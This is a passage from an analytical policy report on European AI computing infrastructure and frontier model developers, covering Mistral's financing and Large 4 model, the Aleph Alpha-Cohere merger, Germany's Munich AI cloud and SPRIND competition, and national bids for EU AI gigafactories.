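The second project is a data centre in Sweden, in which Mistral is investing €1.2 billion, according to a headline in Lecourrier.vn's *Intelligence artificielle : Mistral lève 3 milliards d’euros pour garder de l’élan* (2026). The Swedish company EcoDataCenter is to build the 23-megawatt site in Borlänge, and it is due to open in 2027. Mistral is spending more on this site than it borrowed for its chips in France.

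On 11 August 2026, Mistral announced plans for up to one gigawatt of capacity in Europe by 2030, about 23 times the power at Bruyères-le-Châtel, in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* that almost none of this capacity exists.

To finance it, Mistral sells "European Compute Units", which are promises of computing capacity that buyers can use once Mistral has built it. Buyers commit for about five years and cannot leave early. The first five buyers are ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts.

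These buyers are anchor customers, as the EU will be at the gigafactories, but unlike the EU they bear some of the risk of late delivery. Their orders are weaker evidence of demand than they look, because ASML is a large shareholder and Caisse des Dépôts is a public body, so both have reasons to support Mistral beyond needing chips.

The largest known customer for Mistral's computing capacity is Microsoft, an American company. In July 2026 Microsoft made a multibillion-dollar commitment to computing capacity in Europe under an expanded partnership with Mistral, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal*. It will use part of the infrastructure Mistral is developing, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). Microsoft's payments should make construction easier,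 but Mistral cannot train models on the chips Microsoft is using.

Mistral has also begun to run other developers' models for its customers, starting with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. It is becoming a cloud company as well as a laboratory, so if it had one gigawatt of data centres, only part of that capacity would go to its own research.

### Does Mistral need EuroHPC's machines?

Mistral does not depend on them today. In October 2026, it wrote that it had trained Mistral Large 4, its newest and largest model, from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. It served the first public version from the same infrastructure.

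Public computers gave Mistral some help at the start. When it released its first model in September 2023, Mistral thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy. It also thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, for help with its main cluster. At the time, Mistral had no data centres of its own and was already renting commercial chips.

Mistral stays away from EuroHPC's machines mainly for reasons other than size. Mistral's 3,800 chips equal about 9,500 H100s, while JUPITER has the equivalent of about 24,000. A developer with all of JUPITER for several months would have more computing power than Mistral used for Large 4. But JUPITER serves many scientists and small companies, whereas Mistral can use its own chips without applying for time and can switch them from training to answering customers' requests when it wants to.

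Large 4's training run was also small by the standards of the American leaders. Suppose all 3,800 chips ran for three months at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is about 2.5×10^15 operations a second each:

3,800 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3×10^25 FLOP

That is about 6 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Mistral has not published the length of the run, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but only a very long run would close the gap.

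Gigafactories could still provide Mistral with extra capacity or become its customers. Part of the public purchase will go to finished models and services, and Mistral sells both. Mistral depends more heavily on Nvidia, which supplies the chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel and is also a shareholder.

### The private campuses

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI. Two of the largest projects were closely tied to the government's plans, and both have moved more slowly than the announcements suggested.

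The cloud company Fluidstack, originally British and now American, planned to build a one-gigawatt site at Bosquel, in the Somme, one of the ready-to-use sites the state had identified. It expected to spend about $10 billion. According to Laurent, Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Fluidstack had dropped out to concentrate on the United States. Fluidstack was also supposed to help equip Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, but Mistral did not mention its industrial partners when it announced the loan.

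The other is at Fouju, a village of 650 people south-east of Paris, where the Emirati investment fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia are backing a campus planned to cost €50 billion. They intended to start construction in the second half of 2026 and open the first part by 2028. But in June 2026 planners were still meeting residents, and the regional environmental authority had called the project's scale "extraordinary", according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. In GreenVoice's *Non au projet de DataCenter de Fouju (77) !*, opponents put the project at 11 data centres and 1,400 megawatts, and compare its electricity use to a nuclear power station's output.

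If Fouju is completed, it will be many times larger than any planned gigafactory. Mistral's share of the capacity could matter more to its future than anything EuroHPC offers. Mistral is a founding partner, but that does not show how many chips it will get or what it will pay.

A third campus, at Béthune near Lille, is closer to opening. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, plans to start operating there in late 2026. Mestayer (2026), in *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center*, puts the total investment at €8 billion and expects the site to be among Europe's most powerful. Nebius rents out chips, so any developer able to pay could use them, including Mistral's European competitors.

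### How good are Mistral's models?

Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but uses only 49 billion of them at each step, which makes it cheaper to run than its size suggests. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and released the model for download on 29 October (Euronews, *Mistral releases latest AI model for download*, 2026).

Its strongest independent results are in cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, places Large 4 among the top five in the world on its Cyber Index, well ahead of other open-weight models from outside China. The table gives other results that Mistral has published.

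| Test | Large 4 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a real software flaw, then repairing it | 82% | Highest of any model; Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra near zero |
| Cybench, 40 security exercises | 93% | Among the highest for open-weight models |
| Average of three coding tests measured by Artificial Analysis | 49.8% | Ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max, both Chinese |
| Code quality, rated blind by professionals from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | Claude Opus 5: 4.22; GLM-5.3: 3.60; Kimi K3: 3.59 |

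The two American models scored near zero because they refused to do the task, so the test measures willingness as well as skill. A security team may value a model that does not refuse, but Large 4's score of 82 per cent is not evidence that it is the more capable model.

The blind ratings are a better guide to general coding ability. Large 4 came slightly ahead of the Chinese models and well behind Claude Opus 5. However, Mistral commissioned the comparison, which included no models from OpenAI or Google. Claude Opus 5 is also not Anthropic's strongest model, so Large 4 is probably further behind the best American models than the ratings suggest.

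Mistral calls Large 4 the best open model built in the West (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*), which fits these results. The comparison with Chinese models is closer. Large 4 beats some of the leading ones at coding, but Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models at cybersecurity in October. On balance, Mistral is near the frontier of open-weight models and behind the best closed ones. It also designs, trains and releases its own models, so it counts as an independent frontier entrant if "near the frontier" includes the best open-weight models.

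### The argument over backing a champion

Mistral's backers argue mainly that Europe should have control over the AI it uses. In its August plan, Mistral warned that European industry would come to rely on AI outside Europe's control unless Europe had secure access to computing power. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, described the aim as "building the capacity to develop and run AI on its own terms". Mistral makes a similar case to companies that worry about losing access to closed American models, since a customer that has downloaded Large 4 can keep running it whatever happens to Mistral.

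There are good reasons to concentrate support. Several small laboratories with a few thousand chips each might all fall short of the frontier. A large public contract can also help a company raise private money.

Critics object that the state is picking a winner. Public bodies now own part of Mistral, lend to it and buy from it, which gives them a financial reason to prefer it to a new French competitor. The Scaleup Europe Fund's investment gives the EU the same interest. Mistral's defenders can reply that private investors chose the company first, since they led every funding round. Many of the public programmes are also open to other companies.

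That reply is persuasive for the early years, when Bpifrance was one investor among many. It is weaker for 2026, when an EU-backed fund co-led the largest funding round and a state institution became one of the first five buyers of computing capacity. There is no clear evidence that this support has pushed out another French frontier developer, but it may make it harder for the next one to find public customers.

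The other objection concerns ownership. Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française*, asks how far the "French champion" still controls its capital, given its American, Asian and Gulf investors. No French investor has led any of its five share sales. If foreign shareholders gained control of a company built up with French public support, they could move its research abroad or stop training large models.

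In Stanciuc's account of the September round, the investors included ASML and Samsung, manufacturers with their own uses for AI, and a public European fund set up to keep companies like Mistral in Europe. Foreign money does not automatically bring foreign control, especially when many investors hold small stakes. French law also lets the government block a non-European investor from taking control of a company that develops sensitive AI.

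Open weights would keep Large 4 available after a takeover but would not oblige the new owner to train a successor, so they offer less protection than Mistral's supporters sometimes suggest. The published information on Mistral's shareholders does not show who could force a sale or who decides what the company trains next, which are the important questions for the number of European frontier developers.

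## What has Germany built, and does it have a champion of its own?

Germany has no counterpart to Mistral. Aleph Alpha, its best-known language model company, gave up training large general-purpose models and is now joining Cohere, a larger Canadian company. Germany does have a fully booked AI data centre in Munich, a retail group with its own cloud business, and a €125 million competition to create three European AI laboratories by 2028.

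### Aleph Alpha's turn to small models

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, four years before Mistral started. The company trained its own language models from early on, and many saw it as Germany's answer to OpenAI, as Mukherjee and Pasquini recall in their report on the Cohere deal.

In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than $500 million. The backers included Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. The headline figure was misleading because much of it was research money and future orders rather than payments for shares. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, puts the total venture capital Aleph Alpha has raised at about $126 million.

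The company's models show how far it then moved from the frontier. In August 2024 it released Pharia, which has 7 billion parameters. According to OSAI Index's *Pharia*, the training data came to 7.7 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needed roughly:

6 × 7×10^9 × 7.7×10^12 ≈ 3×10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's GPT-4, released 17 months earlier, took more than sixty times as much by Epoch AI's estimate.

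Aleph Alpha still trains models, but it is not near the frontier. In October 2026 it released Kolibri, an open-weight model that has 78.1 billion parameters and uses 3.46 billion of them for each token (TestingCatalog's *Aleph Alpha releases open-weight Kolibri with 1M context* (2026)). Mistral's Large 4 uses about fourteen times as many per token. Aleph Alpha designed Kolibri to reason in German and to run on computers that its customers control, mainly in public administration and industry (Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026)). According to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), it is not the best open-weight reasoning model but has advantages in German, compliance with EU law and efficiency.

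Aleph Alpha has raised $126 million in venture capital, about as much as Mistral raised in its first funding round. Mistral then raised about €5.7 billion in four more rounds, part of it as debt. Aleph Alpha's $126 million could have bought about 3,700 H100 chips at their original price, with nothing left for researchers or electricity. Because frontier training runs grow so fast, a developer has to keep raising larger sums just to hold its position.

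Factors other than money may also have mattered. Aleph Alpha sold to governments and regulated companies, which often prefer a small model they can run on their own computers to the most capable one. The Mistral founders' years at Google DeepMind and Meta probably also made investors more willing to back them. Aleph Alpha may have fallen behind because it lacked capital, or investors may have held back because its models were already behind.

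### Who will own Aleph Alpha?

Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced their plan to combine on 24 April 2026 and signed an agreement on 16 September. At that point they still needed approval from regulators and expected to complete the deal by the end of the year (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

The deal is much closer to a takeover, though the companies call it a merger. Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent, according to a Handelsblatt report that Mukherjee and Pasquini cite. The company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, while Heidelberg becomes a research centre. But Aleph Alpha's Weinbach will be chief research officer, and his colleague Ilhan Scheer will be chief operating officer. Weinbach's post should give him a strong say in what the company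 trains.

The Schwarz Group, already a shareholder in Aleph Alpha, is the main German investor in the new company. It committed €500 million to Cohere's next funding round as "structured financing", according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). That term can cover loans and convertible securities as well as ordinary shares, so Schwarz's eventual stake cannot be calculated from the sum. The commitment is more than four times what Aleph Alpha raised from all its venture investors.

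Cohere completed the first part of that round on 29 October. It aims to raise up to C$7 billion (€4.7 billion) at a valuation of C$35.7 billion (€23.9 billion), slightly above Mistral's. The valuation includes the new money, so if Cohere raised the full amount entirely by selling shares, the new shares would make up about a fifth of the company. The stake held by Aleph Alpha's former owners would then shrink from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent, not counting any shares they bought in the round.

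Canada's government has secured firmer terms than Germany's. It agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion, and Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and invest about $1.2 billion in computing infrastructure there by 2030, according to *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026). *'Frontier fatalism'* does not list the German government among the investors, and Germany's known contribution is political. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger signed a declaration on AI cooperation with his Canadian counterpart in February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). When the two companies announced their plan ten weeks later, Wildberger predicted that "a global AI champion" would emerge.

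Cohere may well become a champion. It had revenue of $240 million in 2025 and sells its models to companies and governments that want control over their data. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the news agency dpa that the company intends to compete at the technological frontier (Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert Milliarden in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026)). Germany would then have an important research site and one of the headquarters, but most of the company would be owned outside Germany.

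Europe does not lose an active frontier developer in the deal, because Aleph Alpha had already left the frontier. It might have returned if Schwarz had put the €500 million into it instead. That would have been a risky investment, since Aleph Alpha has about 200 employees and the combined company will have more than 1,000.

### The Industrial AI Cloud in Munich

Germany's largest new commercial AI site is the Industrial AI Cloud, which Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia presented in November 2025 as a €1 billion project. It began operating in February 2026 in a renovated data centre in Munich, with more than a thousand Nvidia servers containing up to 10,000 chips. Deutsche Telekom says the site raised the computing power available for AI in Germany by about half.

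Some of the chips are B200s, which each perform just over twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100. If all 10,000 were B200s, the site would have about 23,000 H100-equivalents, close to JUPITER and about two-thirds of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel. The true figure is lower because part of the site uses servers designed for graphics and simulation.

As its name suggests, the cloud mainly serves industry:

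- Siemens offers simulation software on it, which carmakers such as Mercedes-Benz and BMW can use to develop vehicles.
- Agile Robots, a Munich company, needs it to train a model that controls robots.
- SAP and Deutsche Telekom are building services on it for public institutions.
- Perplexity, an American AI search company, uses it for inference in Germany.

Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, called the site "a purely private-sector initiative". The government did not commission it, but the German state is Deutsche Telekom's largest shareholder, and a project funded by the economics ministry was among the first big users.

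Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* reports that customers have booked all of the first stage and that Deutsche Telekom plans to double the number of chips and raise the site's power to 20 megawatts. The expansion will cost just under €250 million. If that covers 10,000 more chips, each would cost about €25,000, half of what Mistral paid per chip for its GB300s. The new chips may be weaker models, or the sum may leave out part of the cost, so the site's computing power will not necessarily double.

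The full order book is good evidence that German industry will pay for AI computing in Germany. It is weaker evidence of demand for sites several times as large, and Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, doubts that an EU gigafactory would have enough customers under the current tender.

### What has anyone trained there?

The best-documented large training run in Munich is for Soofi S, a German-English language model. The KI Bundesverband, the German AI association, coordinates the consortium of research institutes, universities and start-ups that develops the model. The Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy pays for the project.

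The consortium describes the run in detail in Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. It used up to 512 B200 chips, about 5 per cent of the site's maximum, between 24 March and 13 May 2026. The model has 31.6 billion parameters, uses 3.2 billion of them for each token, and went through about 27 trillion tokens of text and code. By the same rule of thumb as for Pharia, the training took:

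6 × 3.2×10^9 × 27×10^12 ≈ 5×10^23 FLOP

That is about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and a sixtieth of the rough estimate for Mistral's Large 4. The run used 253,000 chip-hours. At an assumed price of €3 an hour, the computing would have cost less than €1 million, not counting experiments, data or salaries.

Soofi S does well for its size. In the consortium's tests, it roughly matched models that use 14 to 27 billion parameters for each token, and it beat every model in the comparison from Europe's other sovereign AI projects. It also scored higher than the other fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. But the comparison covered 16 open models of moderate size and left out the strongest closed ones. The consortium adopted the design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano without changes. This was a sensible way to get a usable model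 quickly, because existing software could run it, and it let the team measure the effect of its own data.

The project has given German researchers experience with a complete training run, which few people in Europe have. It has not produced a frontier model or a company that could finance one. Soofi's *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models* describes trials with industrial partners and further models for dialogue, reasoning and AI agents, but no general release of the first model at that stage.

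Munich's computing power would have allowed much more. Suppose a developer had 10,000 B200s for three months and used them at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed of about 2.25×10^15 operations a second:

10,000 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7×10^25 FLOP

This is an upper limit, since not all the chips are B200s, but it is more than twice the estimate for Large 4, so Germany could have hosted a training run of Mistral's size in 2026. But no German developer had both the money and a plan to book the site for such a run, and a customer that large would have displaced most of the others.

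### The Schwarz Group's cloud

Schwarz was already a large user of computing when it moved into AI. Its IT division, Schwarz Digits, runs the STACKIT cloud, which serves the group's own shops as well as outside businesses and public authorities. In November 2025 the group announced an €11 billion data centre at Lübbenau in Brandenburg, south-east of Berlin, at eleven times the cost of the Munich project.

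Under the Cohere deal, the combined company will offer its models on STACKIT to customers in government, finance, defence, health care and other regulated sectors. Schwarz will be both an investor in Cohere and a supplier of the computers on which some of Cohere's customers run its models. Microsoft had a similar position when it invested in OpenAI and hosted its services.

These plans are about running models for customers. Neither Schwarz nor Cohere has said that Cohere will train its largest models at Lübbenau, and Cohere's promise to build computing infrastructure in Canada suggests that much of its own capacity will be there. Cohere also markets its models as able to run on any cloud or on a customer's own machines, so it has little reason to tie itself to one provider. STACKIT could help a German developer that needed chips, but so far Schwarz has used it to attract Cohere, a Canadian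 company.

### SPRIND's competition for new laboratories

The federal government's most direct attempt to create frontier developers is the Next Frontier AI Challenge, run by SPRIND, the Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation in Leipzig. In SPRIND's competitions, several teams work on a hard technical problem and only the best keep their funding.

On 3 December 2025, SPRIND's *LEAPFROGGING OUR WAY TO EUROPEAN SOVEREIGNTY IN AI* set a target of at least three European frontier AI labs. About four months earlier, the federal government had adopted its High-Tech Agenda, a broad strategy for research and technology. The agenda's AI goals include producing a tenth of Germany's economic output with the help of AI by 2030, and bringing at least one gigafactory to Germany. Germany could meet most of these goals with models from other countries, but SPRIND's target requires labs that develop their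 own models as well as sell products.

Teams from more than 30 countries applied. A jury of AI researchers, founders and investors heard the candidates at the end of June 2026, and on 17 July the agency announced ten finalists, as SPRIND (2026) reports. Three teams are from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. Their funding comes in three stages:

| Stage | Teams | Maximum per team | Maximum total |
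|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (until February 2027) | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
| 2 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 (ends autumn 2028) | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |
| All stages | | €26.5 million | €124.5 million |

The jury reviews progress after each stage. At least four teams will drop out in early 2027 and at least three more after the second stage. A team that leaves after the first stage will have received no more than €3 million.

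SPRIND takes no shares in return, and teams may raise private money at any time. The agency also helps them with computing, engineering and building a company. The winners will need far more capital than the prize provides. SPRIND promises to help each of them raise up to €1 billion from public and private investors, but no investor has yet committed the money.

To enter, a team had to propose a way to improve at least one important measure tenfold, such as how much data a system needs, how much energy it consumes or how well it keeps learning after training. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* excludes gradual improvements to existing designs. Jano Costard, who heads SPRIND's competitions, argues that if Europeans copied what the leading labs did five years ago, they would end up "five years behind".

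The resulting projects differ widely. SPRIND's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026) mentions the following approaches:

- world models, which predict how a physical environment will change, for use in robots
- systems that invent industrial hardware
- models that work directly on streams of measurements from machines and other real-world systems
- systems that keep adapting as they interact with the world
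- the automation of scientific discovery
- a model trained on the weights of other neural networks, with the aim of making language models more efficient

Eight of the teams have published their names: After Labs, Aionic Labs, Continuous Intelligence, Feyer, Ontic Labs, Paradigma, UMA and Weight Space Labs. The other two are still working in secret.

Germany is therefore paying for two opposite strategies. The economics ministry's Soofi project took a proven design and concentrated on German data and openness, whereas SPRIND would have rejected such a proposal. The combination makes some sense, because Soofi can give public bodies a usable model soon, while SPRIND's teams might produce something better in several years, or nothing at all.

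### Can new methods make up for smaller computers?

Better training methods can partly make up for having less computing power. Suppose one of SPRIND's labs found a method that needed only a tenth of the usual computing power for the same result. If it then used as much as Mistral used for Large 4, roughly 3×10^25 FLOP, its model would be as good as one trained conventionally with 3×10^26 FLOP. Even that larger amount is somewhat less than xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

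The advantage would also shrink with time. If the computing power used in frontier training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, the leaders would make up a factor of ten in about 17 months, even without learning the new method. Over the two years of the competition, their runs would grow by a factor of 25. If they did learn the method, their larger computers would give them the same lead as before.

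Small labs also have difficulty finding such a method. A technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers have to test it at increasing sizes. Experiments used most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A team with €3 million can afford few large tests, so its results may leave investors unsure whether the idea will work at full size.

There are also reasons to take SPRIND's approach seriously. Large companies have invested heavily in their current methods and may neglect a promising alternative. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, but OpenAI was quicker to turn it into a popular product. An entirely new approach could also make the leaders' experience less valuable, whereas a cheaper version of the current approach would not.

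New methods have the best chance where data are scarcer than chips. Robots cannot learn from trillions of words on the internet, and many industrial measurements belong to the companies that own the machines. A European team with access to factories could have an advantage that an American lab cannot simply buy. But a very good robot controller is not a general-purpose model, so some of SPRIND's winners might lead their field without becoming the kind of frontier developer that would reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese models.

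Private investors have already put much more money into new European labs. AMI Labs in Paris raised more than $1 billion in its first round, Ineffable Intelligence in London raised $1.1 billion, and Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, raised $650 million. A SPRIND finalist that wins every stage will have received about a thirtieth of AMI's first round. SPRIND's Johannes Otterbach takes the private rounds as proof that Europe can finance such companies, and he thinks Europe needs thirty of them. In 2028, the SPRIND winners will have to compete for money and researchers with labs that have a long head start.

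### Many small bets or one large one

None of Germany's projects yet combines frontier models, a German owner and strong state backing:

| | Main role | Own models | Connection with the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Alpha | Developer, joining Cohere | Small models for German users | Political support for the merger |
| Soofi consortium | Publicly funded research | One small open model | Money from the economics ministry |
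| Deutsche Telekom | Runs the Munich site | Hosts other developers' models | The state is its largest shareholder |
| Schwarz Group | Cloud company and investor | Will offer Cohere's models | Public authorities as customers |
| SPRIND's ten teams | New laboratories | In development | Up to €26.5 million each |

Cohere comes closest to being Germany's national AI champion, and a German minister has called it one, but Canada has a better claim to the company. Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz could be national champions in computing without training any frontier models.

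Germany's approach differs from France's partly in timing. French public bodies invested in Mistral after private investors had chosen it, and the company already has customers and a model near the open-weight frontier. SPRIND is looking for unproven companies, and under the rules of its competition most of them will lose their funding. The German method costs little and leaves the state with no shares to protect, so the state has less reason to favour an established company over a newcomer, though the French method gives one company a better chance of surviving an expensive race.

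SPRIND's scheme is also hardly national, since seven of the ten teams come from outside Germany. If a French team wins, German taxpayers will have helped create a competitor to Mistral. The design is reasonable for a policy meant to increase the number of European developers, though a government that only wanted a German supplier would not have chosen it.

SPRIND's whole budget is about a sixth of the €722 million that Mistral borrowed for one order of chips, though Mistral must repay its loan, while SPRIND's teams keep their money. The competition can pay for early research by ten teams, but a lab that succeeds will soon reach the point where Aleph Alpha fell behind. Otterbach wants these companies to have European majority owners. The histories of Mistral and Aleph Alpha suggest that this will be hard. American firms led Mistral's first three funding rounds, and Aleph Alpha's largest known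 German backer ended up financing a company from Toronto.

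## How do national governments compete inside the EU scheme?

Ten governments are competing to host one of the seven planned gigafactory sites. Users from every member state can apply for the EU's computing time, but the host country gets the construction work and the grid investment, and its government controls the computing time that it buys there.

### What a host government decides

Because the states have to match the EU's payment, a consortium cannot win without a firm commitment from its host country, however high its score. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking also lets a government fund only the highest-ranked bid on its territory, which eliminates every other bid from that country.

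A government decides whether its country competes and for which size of site, but it is not supposed to choose the winning company. Before the tender, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking told states not to discuss the content of bids with particular consortia, and to consult companies only in ways open to all companies.

This separation is hard to maintain when public bodies are among the bidders. Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026) lists the members of Spain's bid: the telecoms company Telefónica, the construction company ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing, the Catalan government and SETT, a state-owned technology investor. In Portugal, the state development bank steers the bid for a site at Sines, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). EuroHPC's rules allow public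 bodies to take part in bids this way, but a government with a stake in one bid has little reason to help a rival.

Romania's position shows how much national funding matters. A consortium called Black Sea AI Gigafactory wants to build there, though the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood sees no clear industrial leader behind it. Romania was not among the 18 states that had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the tender opened, and without a Romanian commitment, even an excellent bid for a site there would fail.

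Agence Europe divides the 18 signatories as follows. The contributing countries can help to pay for a site in another state.

| | Potential hosts | Contributing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lot 1 (four medium sites) | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Sweden |
| Lot 2 (three large sites) | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain | None |

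If every winning project stays within one country, at least one potential host will lose in Lot 1 and at least two will lose in Lot 2. Competition is tougher for the large sites, which all five states want to host.

In *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expects the sites to be in at least seven member states. There will be no more than seven projects, so each would be in a different country, with additional countries taking part in any cross-border projects. The award rules allow a country to have more than one site, but a second site would need a second national payment, which few governments are likely to offer.

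### From five sites to seven

The Commission first planned four or five sites but received more than 70 proposals in 2025. That November, Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects* explained that most proposals would have to merge or withdraw and that some states were bound to lose. Von der Leyen had hinted that countries with an AI Factory might get priority, which would have helped Finland, the home of the EuroHPC supercomputer LUMI.

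By the time the tender opened in July 2026, the number of sites had risen from five to seven. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the increase to strong interest in the first round. The extra sites also gave two more governments something to gain, which probably made the scheme easier to agree on.

The increase did not require more EU money for phase 1. The EU has €1 billion available, which would have paid for five large sites at €200 million each. EuroHPC has in effect replaced two of these with four medium sites, offering €200 million to each of the three remaining large sites and €100 million to each medium one.

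On paper, having seven sites instead of five large ones does not reduce Europe's computing power. The five would have had a combined minimum of 200,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1, while the seven have a minimum of 220,000. The more important change is the size of each site. In 2025 the Commission spoke of around 100,000 chips per gigafactory. A consortium can now open a site with 25,000 or 40,000 H100-equivalents, and expanding the site depends on an EU budget that does not exist yet.

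### Germany's bid

Germany's governing parties, the CDU, CSU and SPD, promised in their coalition agreement to bring at least one gigafactory to the country. Five German companies tried to agree on a joint bid, but their talks failed in June 2025.

Six separate proposals for German sites followed. *Pläne für eine europäische KI-Gigafabrik in Deutschland* (Lemke, Bremer et al., 2026), a parliamentary question from the opposition party Die Linke, lists Deutsche Telekom, the Schwarz Group, the cloud company Ionos, the Bavarian government and the industry association Silicon Saxony among the interested parties. German regions were therefore competing with one another before Germany began competing with Spain or Italy.

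Telekom and Schwarz later held talks about a joint gigafactory. When the tender opened, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) still named both among the contenders, and Elektronikpraxis' *EU startet KI-Gigafactories* (2026) added Ionos. About a week later Polarise (2026), a cloud provider from Düsseldorf, said it intended to join a bidding consortium.

Germany's federal government told parliament's budget committee that it wanted to put €805 million from its special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality into a gigafactory. That is about four times the €200 million that a large site needs from member states in phase 1, and about 80 per cent of the maximum of €1 billion over both phases. It is also 17 per cent of €4.7 billion, which is close to the expected cost of a gigafactory, so the government may have started from the EU's 17 per cent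 share and planned to match it.

The government has also looked for customers for a German gigafactory. According to a Handelsblatt report cited by Lemke and colleagues, it invited senior federal and regional officials and industry representatives to a six-hour workshop on 14 January 2026. One aim was to secure an internal commitment to direct public demand for computing power to such a facility.

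Orders from German ministries and universities could help a German site more than the EU's payment, because they would come on top of the joint purchase and might continue for longer. But if these buyers reserve their demand for a German site, gigafactories in Finland or Portugal cannot compete for it, which would weaken the pooling. If other governments did the same, Europe would have seven sites that mainly serve their national public sectors.

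Telekom's doubts about the tender concern exactly this question of demand. In November, chief executive Tim Höttges told reporters that the company would prefer to build in Bavaria but had decided nothing. Bernhard reports two complaints:

- **Too few public orders.** Höttges had expected public buyers to fill 30 to 35 per cent of a site. He now calculates that they would fill at most 10 to 15 per cent.
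- **Too much reserved capacity.** He said that operators would have to keep 60 per cent of their capacity available for the public sector, which would leave expensive chips idle.

Höttges's first complaint is well founded. The EU and the states together may pay up to 34 per cent of the IT investment, but at €2 an hour the phase 1 payments would buy only about 11 per cent of a large site's computing time. His second complaint is harder to reconcile with the tender, in which 60 per cent is the share of the *publicly bought* time that goes to training and development services at large sites. If Höttges meant that figure, the obligation is much smaller than he suggested.

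Höttges said that Telekom's investors could not finance the project on these terms. He also said that Germany absolutely needed a gigafactory and Telekom did not, but that his company wanted one if it could make money from it. Better terms would benefit Telekom, so he had an interest in sounding reluctant, but the company had made no investment decision three weeks before the Lot 2 deadline.

The politicians at the event were more enthusiastic. Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, praised Telekom's Munich data centre as an exemplary investment without state money, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. A gigafactory, by contrast, cannot win the tender without state money.

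Lot 2 closed on 3 December, and there was no public list of bidders by 5 December. If no German consortium took part, the coalition would have to keep its promise outside the current tender, because Germany is not among the potential hosts in Lot 1.

### France's bid

The main French bidder is a consortium called AION. Published figures for its site range from 100 to 200 megawatts, with a possible expansion to one gigawatt. Lockwood puts it at 200 megawatts and 288,000 H100-equivalents. At the same ratio of computing power to electricity, one gigawatt would support about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Colossus 2 has now.

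The French government's pledge is far smaller. On the day the tender opened, it promised to order €100 million of computing capacity from whichever project wins "on French soil", according to Agence Europe. It wants the capacity for public administrations, including research and hospitals.

That is the minimum a Lot 1 site needs in phase 1, and half of what Lot 2 requires. Portugal has likewise offered up to €200 million, the minimum for a large site. Germany's €805 million is therefore exceptional, although it may also have to cover phase 2.

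Because of its pledge, France is competing for one of the medium sites, even though AION plans a site almost three times as large as the full-size minimum for Lot 2. EuroHPC sets no upper limit on size, so AION can build as much as it can finance, but the EU will pay no more than €500 million over both phases.

Private customers would have to pay for nearly all of a site that big, because public buyers would cover so little of it. At €2 an hour each, €200 million from France and the EU would keep about 2,300 H100-equivalents running for five years. That is 9 per cent of a minimum-size first stage and less than 1 per cent of AION at 288,000 H100-equivalents.

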